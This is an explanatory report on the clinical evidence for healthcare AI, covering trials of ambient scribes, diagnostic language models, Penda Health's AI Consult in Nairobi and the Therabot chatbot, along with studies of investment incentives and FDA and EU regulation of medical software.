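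In Wisconsin, the investigators used a language model to score 7,966 notes on a five-point scale. The average was 4.44 for accuracy, 4.57 for thoroughness and 3.97 for pulling information together. Consultant360 concludes that the scribe saved time without loss of quality, but Afshar and Baumann's figures include no comparable scores for notes written without it. Using a language model made it possible to score thousands of notes, but it may rate text that another model wrote too highly.

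Ekstrom found no structured comparison of AI-written and human-written notes in six published evaluations of scribes in real use. The few error analyses elsewhere found frequent omissions, and accuracy fell as consultations became more complex. There is hardly any evidence on visits with an interpreter. A wrong note is most likely to mislead the next doctor after these visits, and an average over routine appointments doesn't show how often such notes are wrong.

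### Do scribes raise bills?

Scribes also affect what hospitals charge. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) compared 698 physicians who adopted a scribe with 867 who did not. Adopters billed 5.8% more relative value units (Medicare's measure of doctors' work), worth about $3,044 a year per physician, and saw 2.8% more patients. Roughly half of the extra billing therefore came from seeing more patients, and the rest from billing more per visit. In the five-centre study, additional visits brought in an estimated $167 a month per clinician, or about $2,000 a year. Neither study was randomised, and both gains are far smaller than the 11% increase in billed work that Riverside announced.

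Companies first sold AI scribes as a way to save doctors time and now also sell them as a way to raise revenue, according to Axios' *Future of Health Care* newsletter. Insurers see that added revenue as a cost. Trilliant Health's *Increased outpatient coding intensity following hospital adoption of AI-enabled scribing* links scribes to a shift towards higher-paid visit codes. A data firm that works with Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers estimates that AI-enabled coding added $2.3 billion to spending over three years, according to HFMA's *Payer study* (2026). That figure covers coding software in general, not just scribes. A hospital-side expert replied that the increase reflects more accurate records.

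The Wisconsin trial offers some support for the hospitals. Professional coders checked 6,110 notes and scored how well the diagnosis codes on the bill matched the note. Notes written with the scribe scored 6.87 out of 10 and the others 5.94. These scores don't measure whether the notes describe the visit correctly. If a scribe records a passing remark about an old back problem as a condition the doctor assessed, the code will match the note but the bill will still be too high. To settle the dispute, someone would have to compare the bills with recordings of the visits.

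For some hospitals, the largest financial gain comes from replacing human scribes rather than from billing. As Wisconsin expanded the software to 556 clinicians after the trial, the number using a remote human scribe fell from 250 to 35, and costs fell by $4.4 million. That is about $20,000 for each clinician who gave up a human scribe, many times the extra revenue in the UCSF study. But few clinicians have a human scribe, and only 12 of the 66 trial participants did.

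### Doctors with a language model on written cases

The first randomised trials of language models as advisers used written cases instead of patients. In *Large language model influence on diagnostic reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians a set of difficult cases. Half of the physicians were randomly assigned to use GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, alongside their usual references. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

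The physicians therefore gained almost nothing from access to a model that diagnosed better than they did. Many asked it short questions, as they would a search engine, instead of pasting in the whole case. Others probably kept to their first idea when the model's answer differed. In a later trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues asked 92 physicians what to do next for each patient instead of what the diagnosis was. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, and about as well as GPT-4 alone, but they took longer over each case.

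Written cases are useful for studying how doctors and models work together, but they already contain the relevant facts. In a clinic, somebody has to get those facts from the patient in a few minutes.

### Fewer errors in Nairobi, but the same recovery

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has twice tested a language model in live consultations. Its tool, AI Consult, runs OpenAI's GPT-4o in the background while a clinician types. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell that the clinician may open, or a red alert that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

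The first study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who read a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Korom, Kiptinness and their colleagues work for Penda, OpenAI and the local government.

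A fall in errors need not lead to a visible change in health. Korom and colleagues report that the tool prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits, which implies that reviewers found an error in about half of all visits. Yet only about one patient in 25 felt no better, so most of the errors that reviewers mark don't affect how a patient feels soon afterwards. A needless antibiotic for a cold is an error, but the cold gets better either way. The harm comes later or falls on someone else, as with antibiotic resistance or high blood pressure that nobody follows up.

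The result also depended on who graded the records. Physicians found a 13% reduction in treatment errors, while GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model, found a 22% reduction in the same kind of records. A language model may catch errors that tired reviewers miss, or it may rate records more highly when a related model helped shape them.

The second study was the randomised trial by Agweyu and colleagues. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes the trial's main result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the 23% figure adjusts for the clinic and the clinician. The adjustment matters because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at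 another the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at some clinics are sicker, the raw comparison mixes the tool's effect with differences between the clinics' patients. The adjusted estimate is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

Reviewers again preferred the records from clinicians with the tool. However, the trial found no clear improvement in the specific decisions it checked. Among patients with a fever, the decision on antibiotics was correct for 42% in the AI group and 46% in the control group. The tool made no significant difference to the diagnosis of high blood pressure or the treatment of malnourished children. Some of these subgroups were too small to rule out a benefit. Still, plans may have improved partly because clinicians wrote them down more fully, since the tool checks notes for gaps.

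As with the alerts for deteriorating patients, much of the potential benefit was lost because clinicians often didn't fully follow the advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of them, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and partly in 57.3%. The panel thought the clinician's choice was unjustified in 72% of cases.

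Running the model cost about 4 cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents per patient. At that price, even a very small health benefit would be worth the cost. But Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, told Michigan Public that a study would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

### Chatbots for patients

A trial of a chatbot that treats mental illness can measure a patient outcome directly, because the illness is defined by its symptoms. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) tested Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College built to treat mental illness. The trial randomised 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to four weeks of Therabot or to a waiting list.

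Reports of the trial usually quote a 51% average reduction in symptoms of depression, which compares Therabot's users with themselves at the start. After eight weeks, their scores had fallen by 7.9 points on a 27-point scale, but the scores of people on the waiting list had also fallen, by 4.2 points. More than half of the improvement would probably have happened without the chatbot, much as nearly half of Nabla's apparent saving happened without Nabla. The remaining 3.7 points are a substantial effect. Anxiety scores fell by 3.2 points among Therabot's users and by 1.1 points among people on the waiting list.

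It is easy for a treatment to do better than a waiting list, because people on the list know they are missing something and some put off seeking other help while they wait. The trial therefore shows that Therabot is better than waiting, but not that it is as good as a therapist. Staff also watched the conversations and stepped in when someone expressed suicidal thoughts or the chatbot gave unsuitable advice. The result may not apply to the general-purpose chatbots that most people use for their mental health, which nobody supervises in this way.

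Some chatbots prepare patients for an appointment. Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomised 2,069 patients in China to talk to a chatbot before seeing a specialist or to see the specialist directly. The chatbot collected the patient's history and gave the specialist a summary. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes with the chatbot, compared with 4.4 without it, and doctors rated the coordination of care more highly. The shorter consultation time is a useful process outcome in a crowded hospital, as long as doctors don't miss more as a result.

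Other people ask a chatbot whether they need a doctor. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a study led from Oxford, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 members of the British public written descriptions of a medical problem. Participants had to name a condition that might explain it and decide what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either one of three language models or whatever source they would normally use at home.

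| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

The people using a model did no better than the control group. They often left out important symptoms and often failed to pick out the right condition when a model mentioned it among several others. Nobody in the study was ill, and a person in pain might describe it either more or less fully than someone working from a script. But the study shows that a model's score on medical questions is a poor guide to how much the public will benefit from using it. In the first GPT-4 trial, doctors also failed to get from the model what it could do alone.

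### When the tested model is out of date

Enrolment in the Kenyan trial ended in July 2025, and the paper came out a year later, when GPT-4o was two years old. Better models were already available when Korom and colleagues published their earlier study, which used GPT-4.1 to grade GPT-4o's work. The Oxford study also tested GPT-4o, along with two weaker models. The best models of late 2026 are several generations newer and far more capable, and none of these trials tested the chatbots that doctors use today.

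Products can also change during a trial. Afshar and Baumann warn that the vendor controls the scribe, so nobody can be sure it works the same way in week 15 as in week 2. They checked for sudden shifts in the data every two weeks and found none. Rokach writes that prospective AI trials often evaluate "moving targets".

The results of an AI trial can still be useful after a new model comes out, because a trial measures several things and some go out of date more slowly than others. The error rate goes out of date fastest. The 4% of red alerts that the Kenyan panel thought unsafe or inappropriate, the omissions in UCLA's notes and the models' 56% on choosing a course of action all describe particular software, and current models should do better on each. Agweyu and colleagues accept this, and call their results a benchmark for their time, not a fixed estimate of what such tools can do.

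People's behavior probably changes more slowly than AI models improve. Clinicians who ignore good advice because the waiting room is full will not necessarily follow slightly better advice. UCLA's physicians did not use the scribe in two-thirds of visits, and a more accurate scribe might change that only a little if the reason was habit or the type of visit. In the Oxford study, the models alone named a relevant condition 95% of the time, so greater medical knowledge could add at most 5 percentage points. The rate fell by more than 60 points when people talked to the models.

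The division isn't absolute, because a better model can change how people use it. A model that asks about the missing symptom, as a good doctor would, could recover much of what the Oxford participants lost. Penda's experience shows how much design can matter. Clinicians had to ask the first version of AI Consult for advice, and they did so in about 60% of visits. The second version checks every visit automatically. A more capable model can also be a worse product if it is slower. Penda preferred GPT-4o to models that reason for longer, because it is awkward for clinicians to act on advice that arrives after they have explained the plan to the patient.

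Greater accuracy can also make people less careful. A doctor who finds a mistake in every fifth note will read them all, but one who finds a mistake in every 500 notes may stop reading them, and the remaining mistakes then go into the record. Researchers can measure a new model's error rate in weeks instead of years by running it on the consultations from an old trial and having the same kind of panel grade its advice. But they can only find out whether clinicians still check the model's work by watching them use it.

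## Does investment produce clinical evidence?

Healthcare AI companies can use investment to fund trials, but they often have no reason to run them. The few studies that compare health companies' funding with their evidence have found a weak link or none, although they are too crude to show that money discourages trials. A more likely explanation for the shortage of trials is that a company that can already sell its product expects to lose money by testing it. A company has a financial reason to run a trial if buyers won't pay without proof.

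### Valuations and publications

The blood-testing company Theranos reached a valuation of $9 billion without publishing any peer-reviewed research and closed in 2018, according to The Stanford Daily. John Ioannidis, a professor of medicine at Stanford University, had criticised its "stealth research" in 2015. In a 2019 study, Ioana Cristea, Eli Cahan and Ioannidis asked whether other highly valued health companies also lacked peer-reviewed research.

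Muoio's *Most digital health unicorns lack peer-reviewed research data* describes a study of 47 healthcare "unicorns", startups that had reached a valuation of $1 billion or more, taken from a CB Insights list. Eighteen were still private, and 29 had "exited", usually by being bought by another company or listing on a stock exchange. The researchers searched PubMed for papers that the companies had helped write and counted how often other papers cited them.

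The 18 current health unicorns had published 425 papers, 34 of them with 50 or more citations, according to MedCity News' *Health unicorns' valuations often outweigh their body of peer-reviewed research, study finds* (2019). The 29 exited unicorns had published 413, 47 of them with 50 or more citations. A few companies published most of the papers. The genetic testing company 23andMe had 107, while the insurer Oscar Health had none. Companies with higher valuations did not publish significantly more or less.

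The study behind that finding could easily have missed a moderate link, because a correlation has to exceed about 0.29 to be statistically significant with 47 companies, and about 0.47 with 18. *Voice is the New Blood*, an article about startups that look for signs of illness in people's voices, nevertheless states that publishing has been found not to affect a company's valuation "in any way", which a sample of this size could not establish.

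The study is also a poor guide to healthcare AI. Most of the exited companies were in biotechnology or pharmaceuticals. Racquel Bracken of the venture firm Venrock objected that the sample was more digital than biological, and Cahan replied that fewer than a third of the companies were in digital health. His reply answers her objection, but it means that at most 15 of the companies resemble those selling AI to hospitals. Publishing papers is also not the same as running trials, and an insurer has less to publish than a company that sells a diagnostic test.

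Another investor, Nina Kjellson of Canaan Partners, argued that publications are only a small part of what keeps private research rigorous. Investors examine a company's unpublished data before they buy a stake, but Ioannidis doubts that this is enough. He told MedCity News that even investors with medical degrees may not understand the science in a narrow field, and that as a journal editor he usually relies on specialists himself. He suggests that a single well-documented paper could be enough to support a company's main claim, and isn't asking startups to publish constantly.

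### Funding and trials

Another 2019 study, by Safavi and colleagues, examined the 20 best-funded private US digital health companies. A quarter of them focused on data analytics, a category that included AI, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Top 20 digital health companies by funding*. Most of the companies' published studies used healthy volunteers, few were randomised trials of clinical effectiveness, and none tested whether a product cut costs or improved access to care. Healthcare Innovation's *New Health Affairs Study* (2019) quotes the findings at length.

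All 20 companies were well funded, so the study cannot show whether companies with less money do better or worse. It does show that ample funding doesn't guarantee good evidence. In AJMC's *Digital health promises as yet unfulfilled for high-need, high-cost populations*, two of the study's authors give activity trackers as an example of what good evidence would require. Researchers would have to find out whether people keep wearing the tracker, whether it prevents obesity, and whether rates of heart disease then fall. A company can answer the first question in months but needs years to answer the last.

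The most useful study, *Assessing the Clinical Robustness of Digital Health Startups* (Day, Shah and colleagues, 2022), covers 224 US companies that sold products for preventing, diagnosing or treating disease and had together raised $8.2 billion. Three of the five authors worked for Rock Health, which supplied the data. Each company's "clinical robustness" score is the number of its trials on ClinicalTrials.gov plus the number of its FDA filings.

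The average score was 2.5 and the median was 1. Ninety-eight companies (44%) scored zero, and 32 of those made at least one numerical claim about health benefits on their websites. Forty-five companies, a fifth of the sample, scored 5 or more and accounted for about 70% of all the trials and filings.

Day and colleagues report "no correlation" between the score and total funding, but their r² of 0.08 means a weak correlation of about 0.28, positive or negative. Funding accounts for only 8% of the variation in scores, but by the usual test, a correlation that large among 224 companies would arise by chance far less than once in a thousand times. The paper doesn't give the direction, but it is probably positive, because older companies have had longer both to raise money and to run trials. The score correlated more strongly with company age, at about 0.42, so age might explain the whole link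 with funding.

The score is a rough measure of evidence. A 510(k) filing counts as much as a randomised trial, and a trial that failed counts as much as one that succeeded. A company that files for three versions of the same device gets three points. Day and colleagues acknowledge that trials and filings are only proxies for effectiveness, but they still report no correlation between funding and "clinical impact", which the score can't measure.

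More recent work adds little. *Top-funded digital health companies offering lifestyle interventions for dementia prevention* (Vinay, Probst and colleagues, 2025) applied Safavi's method to ten companies that had raised €128.5 million in total. It found nine relevant studies, from only three of the companies. Neurotrack had raised the most, €50.2 million, but had no studies. Beynex, which had raised €0.1 million, had two, as did Constant Therapy Health, which had raised €29.4 million. Seven of the nine studies included a randomised trial, but the average number of participants was 59 and no study showed that a product prevented dementia. Vinay and colleagues conclude that funding doesn't reflect clinical effectiveness. That describes these ten companies fairly, but the sample is so small that a couple of new papers from Neurotrack could reverse the pattern.

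A much larger dataset exists for AI. *Mapping AI startup investment and innovation in healthcare* (Zahlan, Soh and Clarysse, 2026) covers 3,807 AI health startups founded between 2010 and 2024, which had raised $63.2 billion, including $18.5 billion for drug discovery. It does not assess whether the startups had tested their products on patients. Linking its records to trial registers would show far better than any of the earlier studies whether investment produces clinical evidence.

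| Study | Companies | Measure of evidence | Link with funding or valuation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cristea, Cahan and Ioannidis | 47 health unicorns | Papers and citations | None significant |
| Safavi and colleagues | 20 top-funded digital health companies | Published studies | No less-funded companies to compare |
| Day and colleagues | 224 US digital health startups | Trials plus FDA filings | Weak, r² of 0.08 |
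| Vinay and colleagues | 10 dementia-prevention companies | Published studies | None apparent |

### Why a missing correlation proves little

If the true correlation between funding and trials were zero, funding might have no effect on trials, or it might have opposing effects that cancel out. A large funding round lets a company pay for a trial, but it may also bring in investors who would rather spend the money on sales staff.

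Timing can also hide an effect. Day and colleagues collected their funding and trial data in the same few months of 2021. If a company raised $100 million that spring, the data would include the money but not the trials it later paid for.

Companies also differ in what they sell. A startup that makes a heart monitor needs FDA clearance and probably some clinical studies. One that offers health coaching through an app may need neither, and it may attract more money because it can grow faster. Among companies like these, the better-funded ones would run fewer trials, even if an extra $10 million led each company to run more trials than it otherwise would.

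Errors in the data also bias the correlation towards zero. Day and colleagues counted only trials that listed the company as a sponsor or collaborator, so they would miss some university trials of a company's product, and these trials are often the largest.

Finally, every company in these studies had investors. Without investment, many of them would not exist and would have run no trials. A better test would follow companies before and after a funding round and compare them with similar companies that raised less over the same period.

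### Why a company might skip a trial

Because the correlations are largely inconclusive, the case that investment fails to produce trials depends mostly on incentives. A venture fund buys a share of a startup and makes money by selling it, usually after a larger company buys the startup or the startup lists on a stock exchange. Until then, an unprofitable startup has to raise each round of funding before the last one runs out. Sardar and Lee (2024), in *Venture Capital's Role in Driving Innovation in Cardiovascular Digital Health*, explain that investors also gain influence over the company's strategy. Lee invests in startups herself, and she and Sardar warn that the search for quick returns can conflict with the need to show that a product is safe and effective.

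Trials of patient outcomes are slow compared with raising money for a startup. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and published its main result in 2026. Garner Health, which helps employees choose doctors, raised $118 million in one round and another $100 million three months later, according to Rock Health.

Short time horizons also occur outside AI and startups. Khan, Sauve and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient/Industry Trade-off in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, argue that industry funders favour short studies that leave out long-term effects on patients. But they also cite a finding that only 18% of randomised diabetes trials had a main outcome that was important to patients. Diabetes research still relies heavily on surrogate outcomes despite decades of experience with trials.

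While a trial runs, the company has to show investors something other than its results. Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that startups' valuations depend far more on milestones such as FDA clearance than on evidence of benefit, and that insurers then pay for cleared devices whether or not the devices help patients. This is plausible, but the researchers collected no data on valuations and instead cite a paper on assessing device startups and two reports on funding.

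There is more direct evidence that investors reward sales. The venture firm a16z found a reasonable correlation between the valuations of growing listed companies, including health companies, and their "rule of 40" scores, which add revenue growth to profit margin. If a company with $100 million in revenue spends $6 million on a trial, its score falls by six points that year, and any extra sales from the trial come later.

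Some of those extra sales may go to competitors. Once a trial shows that one product for reading mammograms works, hospitals may assume that a cheaper one works too. The maker of the cheaper product can get 510(k) clearance without repeating the trial. Economists call this free riding, and it makes each company want someone else to pay for the research.

*AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (Shermatov, Robin and Geuna, 2026) offers indirect support. Shermatov and colleagues found that companies that brought AI devices to market had higher output per worker, but the gains in profit margins were weaker and disappeared in some analyses. They suggest that new competitors are pushing prices down. If so, a company can't count on high prices to recover the cost of a trial. However, the study didn't cover trials, and prices could be falling for other reasons.

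Free riding has limits. *Metabolic profiling*, a review of technologies that measure the chemicals in blood and other samples, reports that many companies in that field have made peer-reviewed papers part of their business strategy. Rivals find independent validation hard to copy or buy. A trial of a named AI product could give its maker the same advantage if customers care which product researchers tested.

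The last deterrent is the risk of a null result. In the review by Zhou and colleagues, 25 of 65 trials of prediction tools found no significant benefit. A null result gives competitors a sales argument, while a company that hasn't run a trial can still point to its accuracy figures and satisfied customers. The company may also have replaced the software by the time the trial ends. *AI Will Deliver Care to Billions* (Wright, Zercher and colleagues, 2026), a report by the investment data firm PitchBook, observes that models improve much faster than studies can follow. Even a positive result is then less useful, because customers can ask whether it applies to the new version.

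### What investors say they reward

In its mid-2026 overview, Rock Health lists four lasting advantages that came up repeatedly in its conversations with investors: founders who know the healthcare organisations they sell to, control over more of the customer's daily work, engineers who adapt the product on site, and partnerships with organisations that buyers already trust. Clinical trials are not among them, although Rock Health notes that the list isn't exhaustive.

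Elsewhere in the overview, Rock Health describes a renewed focus on "measurable outcomes". But its two examples of mental health companies with outside safety evaluations, Jimini Health and The Path, raised only $17 million and $14.3 million.

Buyers can also treat partnerships as evidence. Abridge has partnered with the American Diabetes Association and the American Academy of Family Physicians on clinical validation. The work may lead to useful studies, but a respected partner reassures buyers as soon as the company announces the deal, whatever the studies later find.

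The emphasis on founders could help or hurt. Someone who has worked on a ward is more likely to know which outcomes matter to patients, but investors also value such founders for knowing how hospitals buy. In any case, few founders are clinicians. Zahlan and colleagues found that people with only a clinical background had founded 178 of the 3,807 startups, or less than 5%. Technical and business backgrounds were the most common.

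Wright and colleagues at PitchBook write that, since most US doctors now use AI, investors should ask which tools will become embedded deeply enough to produce "switching costs and recurring revenue". This favours selling a tool before testing it. Once a hospital has trained its staff on a tool and connected it to the record system, removing it is expensive, so the hospital may keep it even after a disappointing trial.

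Wright and colleagues think investors have neglected the problem of outcomes data. The standard US quality measures are based on past data from whole populations, such as the share of a health plan's members who had a screening test. They are a poor fit for software that adjusts one patient's care from day to day. Wright and colleagues argue that insurers will need better measures before they can pay for AI-enabled care on a large scale, and that companies developing such measures deserve more investment. Poor measures are an obstacle to paying for results, but less of an obstacle to a trial, which can collect its own data on deaths, symptoms or hospital admissions.

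### An example with numbers

An invented example shows how much depends on the buyer. A startup already sells a hospital alert that nobody has tested in a trial. A trial would cost $6 million and has a 50% chance of a positive result. A positive result would bring in new customers and add $10 million in profit. A null result would drive some existing customers away and cost $8 million in profit. The expected value of running the trial, in millions of dollars, is

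0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 − 6 = −5

The startup expects to lose $5 million, so it doesn't run the trial. Now suppose that payers change their rule. They pay nothing for the alert until a trial shows that it works, and then the startup earns $40 million. A null result costs it nothing beyond the trial, because it had no sales to lose. The expected value becomes

0.5 × 40 − 6 = 14

| | Payment without a trial | Payment only after a positive trial |
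| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive result | Gains $10 million | Gains $40 million |
| Null result | Loses $8 million | No change |
| Cost of the trial | $6 million | $6 million |
| Expected value of the trial | −$5 million | +$14 million |
| Chance of success needed to break even | 78% | 15% |

The alert, the trial and the chance of success are the same in both cases. Under the first rule, the startup would run the trial only if it were at least 78% sure of a positive result, and a company that sure has little need to test the alert. Under the second rule, it would run the trial if the chance of a positive result were at least 15%.

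The first rule also favours easier questions. Suppose the startup could instead run a $1 million study of the alert's accuracy. There is a 90% chance of a good result, which would add $4 million in profit, and a bad result would lose the same $8 million as before. The expected value is 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 8 − 1, or $1.8 million. A sensible company would run this study and skip the trial of patient outcomes. This fits the finding by Abulibdeh and colleagues that 28 of 34 registered trials had a surrogate as their main outcome.

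The same calculation can include free riding. A positive result might create $20 million in profit, but half would go to rivals with similar products. The startup would need to keep the full $20 million just to break even.

Much of the $8 million that the startup would lose from a null result is money hospitals would save by not paying for an alert that doesn't help. The startup has no reason to count that saving, so it may skip a trial that would be worth running for the health system as a whole.

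Changing the payment rule has drawbacks. If the $40 million arrived three years later and investors wanted a return of 30% a year, it would be worth about $18 million today, and the trial's expected value would fall from $14 million to about $3 million. A slower or more expensive trial might not be worth running even under the second rule. The startup may also oppose the change. If it earns $30 million from selling the untested alert, it would rather keep that than run a trial with an expected value of $14 million.

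### When companies do run trials

In the same example, the second rule means the startup has no income from the alert until the trial ends, so someone has to pay for the $6 million trial and the company's other expenses until then. The median funding round in the first half of 2026 was $14 million, according to Rock Health, and the trial would use more than 40% of that. Few startups could borrow against a 50% chance of success, so the money would have to come from investors or public grants. Sardar and Lee credit venture capital with paying for repeated improvements and early tests of new products, but they call for publicly funded, independent studies of how venture capital affects patients and costs.

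Companies support much of the existing evidence. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found 131 studies of 36 commercial products that analyse images of the eye. In 81 of the studies, the manufacturer provided funding, its staff or affiliated researchers were co-authors, or both; the other 50 were independent. The companies' involvement is a reason to read the results carefully, but without it there might have been far fewer studies. Even with their support, the median product had two studies, and seven of the 36 had none.

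Some company-backed studies have been very large. Vara staff took part in the German breast-screening study of 463,094 women, and OpenAI staff co-wrote the first Nairobi study, which covered 39,849 visits. Both studies had favourable results, and both companies had a commercial interest in such results.

Makers of digital therapeutics, software products that treat a disease, have gone further. Amyx, Alebouyeh and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the evidence supporting FDA-authorized digital therapeutics, before and after authorization*, found 436 studies of 45 products that the FDA had authorised or cleared between 2019 and 2022. The median was seven studies per product, with a range of zero to 73. Not all of these products use AI, and the total includes pilot studies, so it isn't directly comparable with counts of registered trials. Still, it shows that software can accumulate a substantial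 body of research. One plausible reason is that people naturally ask whether a treatment makes patients better, while a tool that flags scans can be sold on its accuracy.

Buyers' standards seem to matter. Day and colleagues found that companies selling to employers had an average score of 3.1, compared with 2.7 for those selling to hospitals and doctors, 2.2 for those selling to consumers and 2.0 for those selling to insurers. They suggest that employers, who pay for much of Americans' health insurance, may set the highest standards. The difference is small, and fewer than 12% of the companies sold to employers, so a few very active ones could account for it.

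The low score for insurers casts doubt on the idea that payers will insist on evidence. Insurers may not have been asking for it, or they may have been buying products that need no FDA filing, which would lower the score. Safavi and colleagues gave a related explanation for the weak evidence they found in 2019. Most US payers pay providers for each service rather than for results, so a hospital gains little from choosing the product with the best evidence. They hoped that payment for results would create demand for proof, but thought it might be too early to expect this.

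By 2026, hospitals and other customers had so many AI products to choose from that they had come to expect a measurable return on investment and had little patience for failed launches, according to Rock Health. That return is financial, so a scribe that raises billing can achieve it within months, while a sepsis alert that saves lives may never do so if the hospital earns nothing extra from the patients who survive. Pressure from buyers will produce evidence about whatever they are paying for, which at present is often saved time or added revenue.

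## What do regulators, payers and hospitals require before a tool is used?

Most healthcare AI can reach patients without a randomised trial. Regulators decide whether a company may sell a tool, payers decide whether to pay for it, and hospitals decide whether to install it, but few ask for proof that patients do better. The main exception is Germany, where public insurers pay for some health apps while their makers run comparative studies.

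### Three routes through the FDA

The FDA regulates software only if it counts as a medical device. It sorts devices into three classes by risk, and the class largely determines what a company has to submit. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) notes that most AI devices have been in Class II, the moderate-risk class.

The usual route for Class II is 510(k) clearance. The company has to show that its device is substantially equivalent in intended use, technology and performance to one already on sale. For software that marks possible nodules on lung scans, the company might run it on a few hundred stored scans and compare its accuracy with the older product's. The older product may itself have been cleared by comparison with an even older one, so a line of products can gain clearance without anyone studying whether patients benefit.

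If a new kind of device has no existing device to be compared with and its risk is low or moderate, the company can make a De Novo request, and the FDA judges the device on its own evidence. The FDA used this process in 2018 to authorise the first software that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the image. Its maker had tested it on 900 people in primary care clinics, but the study measured agreement with expert readers, not whether fewer people lost their sight. Once the FDA grants a request, later companies can use that device as the comparison for a 510(k), which makes free riding easier.

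Class III devices, which carry the highest risk, need premarket approval. This is the only one of the three routes that generally requires clinical evidence, though the study need not be randomised. Few AI products take this route. According to RAPS (2025), of the 903 AI devices on the FDA's list at the end of August 2024, 877 had come through 510(k) and 22 through De Novo, so at most four had premarket approval.

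Software changes more often than most devices. The FDA normally requires a new 510(k) or a supplement to the original approval for a significant change. Since 2022, a company has been able to submit a predetermined change control plan with its first application, describing the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. For example, it might retrain an image reader on pictures from another brand of scanner, if accuracy stays above an agreed level. This removes a reason to leave an outdated model on the market. But showing that the new version is as accurate as the old one would not show that an earlier trial's results still apply.

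### Which software counts as a device?

Much healthcare software is not legally a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded software for administration, for supporting a healthy lifestyle unrelated to disease, for electronic patient records, and for storing or displaying certain data. Billing and scheduling tools therefore need no authorisation. An ambient scribe that only drafts notes probably doesn't either, though one that also suggests diagnoses is harder to classify.

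The act also excluded some decision support for clinicians. In guidance dated 29 January 2026, the FDA (2026) explains the four conditions that such software must meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as the trace from a heart monitor.
2. It works from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and published guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, who makes the decision.
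4. It lets the professional check the basis for each recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

Software that gives one specific answer instead of a list of options fails the third condition. But under the 2026 guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

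| FDA does not intend to require authorisation | FDA still requires authorisation |
| --- | --- |
| Predicting a patient's future risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicting a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommending an antibiotic from symptoms and past treatment | Recommending one after analysing spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
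| Summarising a radiologist's findings and suggesting a diagnosis | Finding the abnormality in the image |
| Estimating the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicting death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide urgent care |

Whether the FDA regulates decision-support software as a medical device depends on the type of data and the urgency of the decision, not on how much evidence the company has. A language model that helps a doctor choose a treatment from notes and guidelines could be exempt without a trial. The FDA recommends that companies describe how they validated the software so that doctors can judge it for themselves, but this protects patients only if doctors do so.

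Alerts for sepsis, stroke or a deteriorating patient still count as medical devices because staff have little time to question them. But the FDA's list of AI devices includes very few predictors based on health records, so hospitals are probably using many alerts that the agency has never reviewed.

Software that advises patients directly also counts as a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk types. Whether a product is legally a device depends on what its maker intends it for. A chatbot sold to treat depression is therefore a device, but a general-purpose chatbot may not be, even if millions of people ask it about depression.

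The FDA loosened its approach quickly. It published the first version of the guidance on 6 January 2026 without seeking public comment. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) describes this as unusual for changes of this size. The commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". On 7 January the agency withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026). The later version of the new guidance, dated 29 January, still lists the withdrawn document among the FDA's existing policies.

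Generative AI that does count as a device has no settled regulatory route. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on an approach partly modelled on how human clinicians qualify.

### Europe and Britain

The EU's Medical Device Regulation is stricter than US law about which software needs outside review. Software that informs a diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa, the second of four risk levels, and an independent body must certify it. Every company must also produce a clinical evaluation, an assessment of the clinical data on its device. For most software, those data can come from old records, published papers or studies of an equivalent product. A company normally has to run its own clinical investigation only for an implant or a Class III device, with some exceptions, and the investigation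 need not be randomised.

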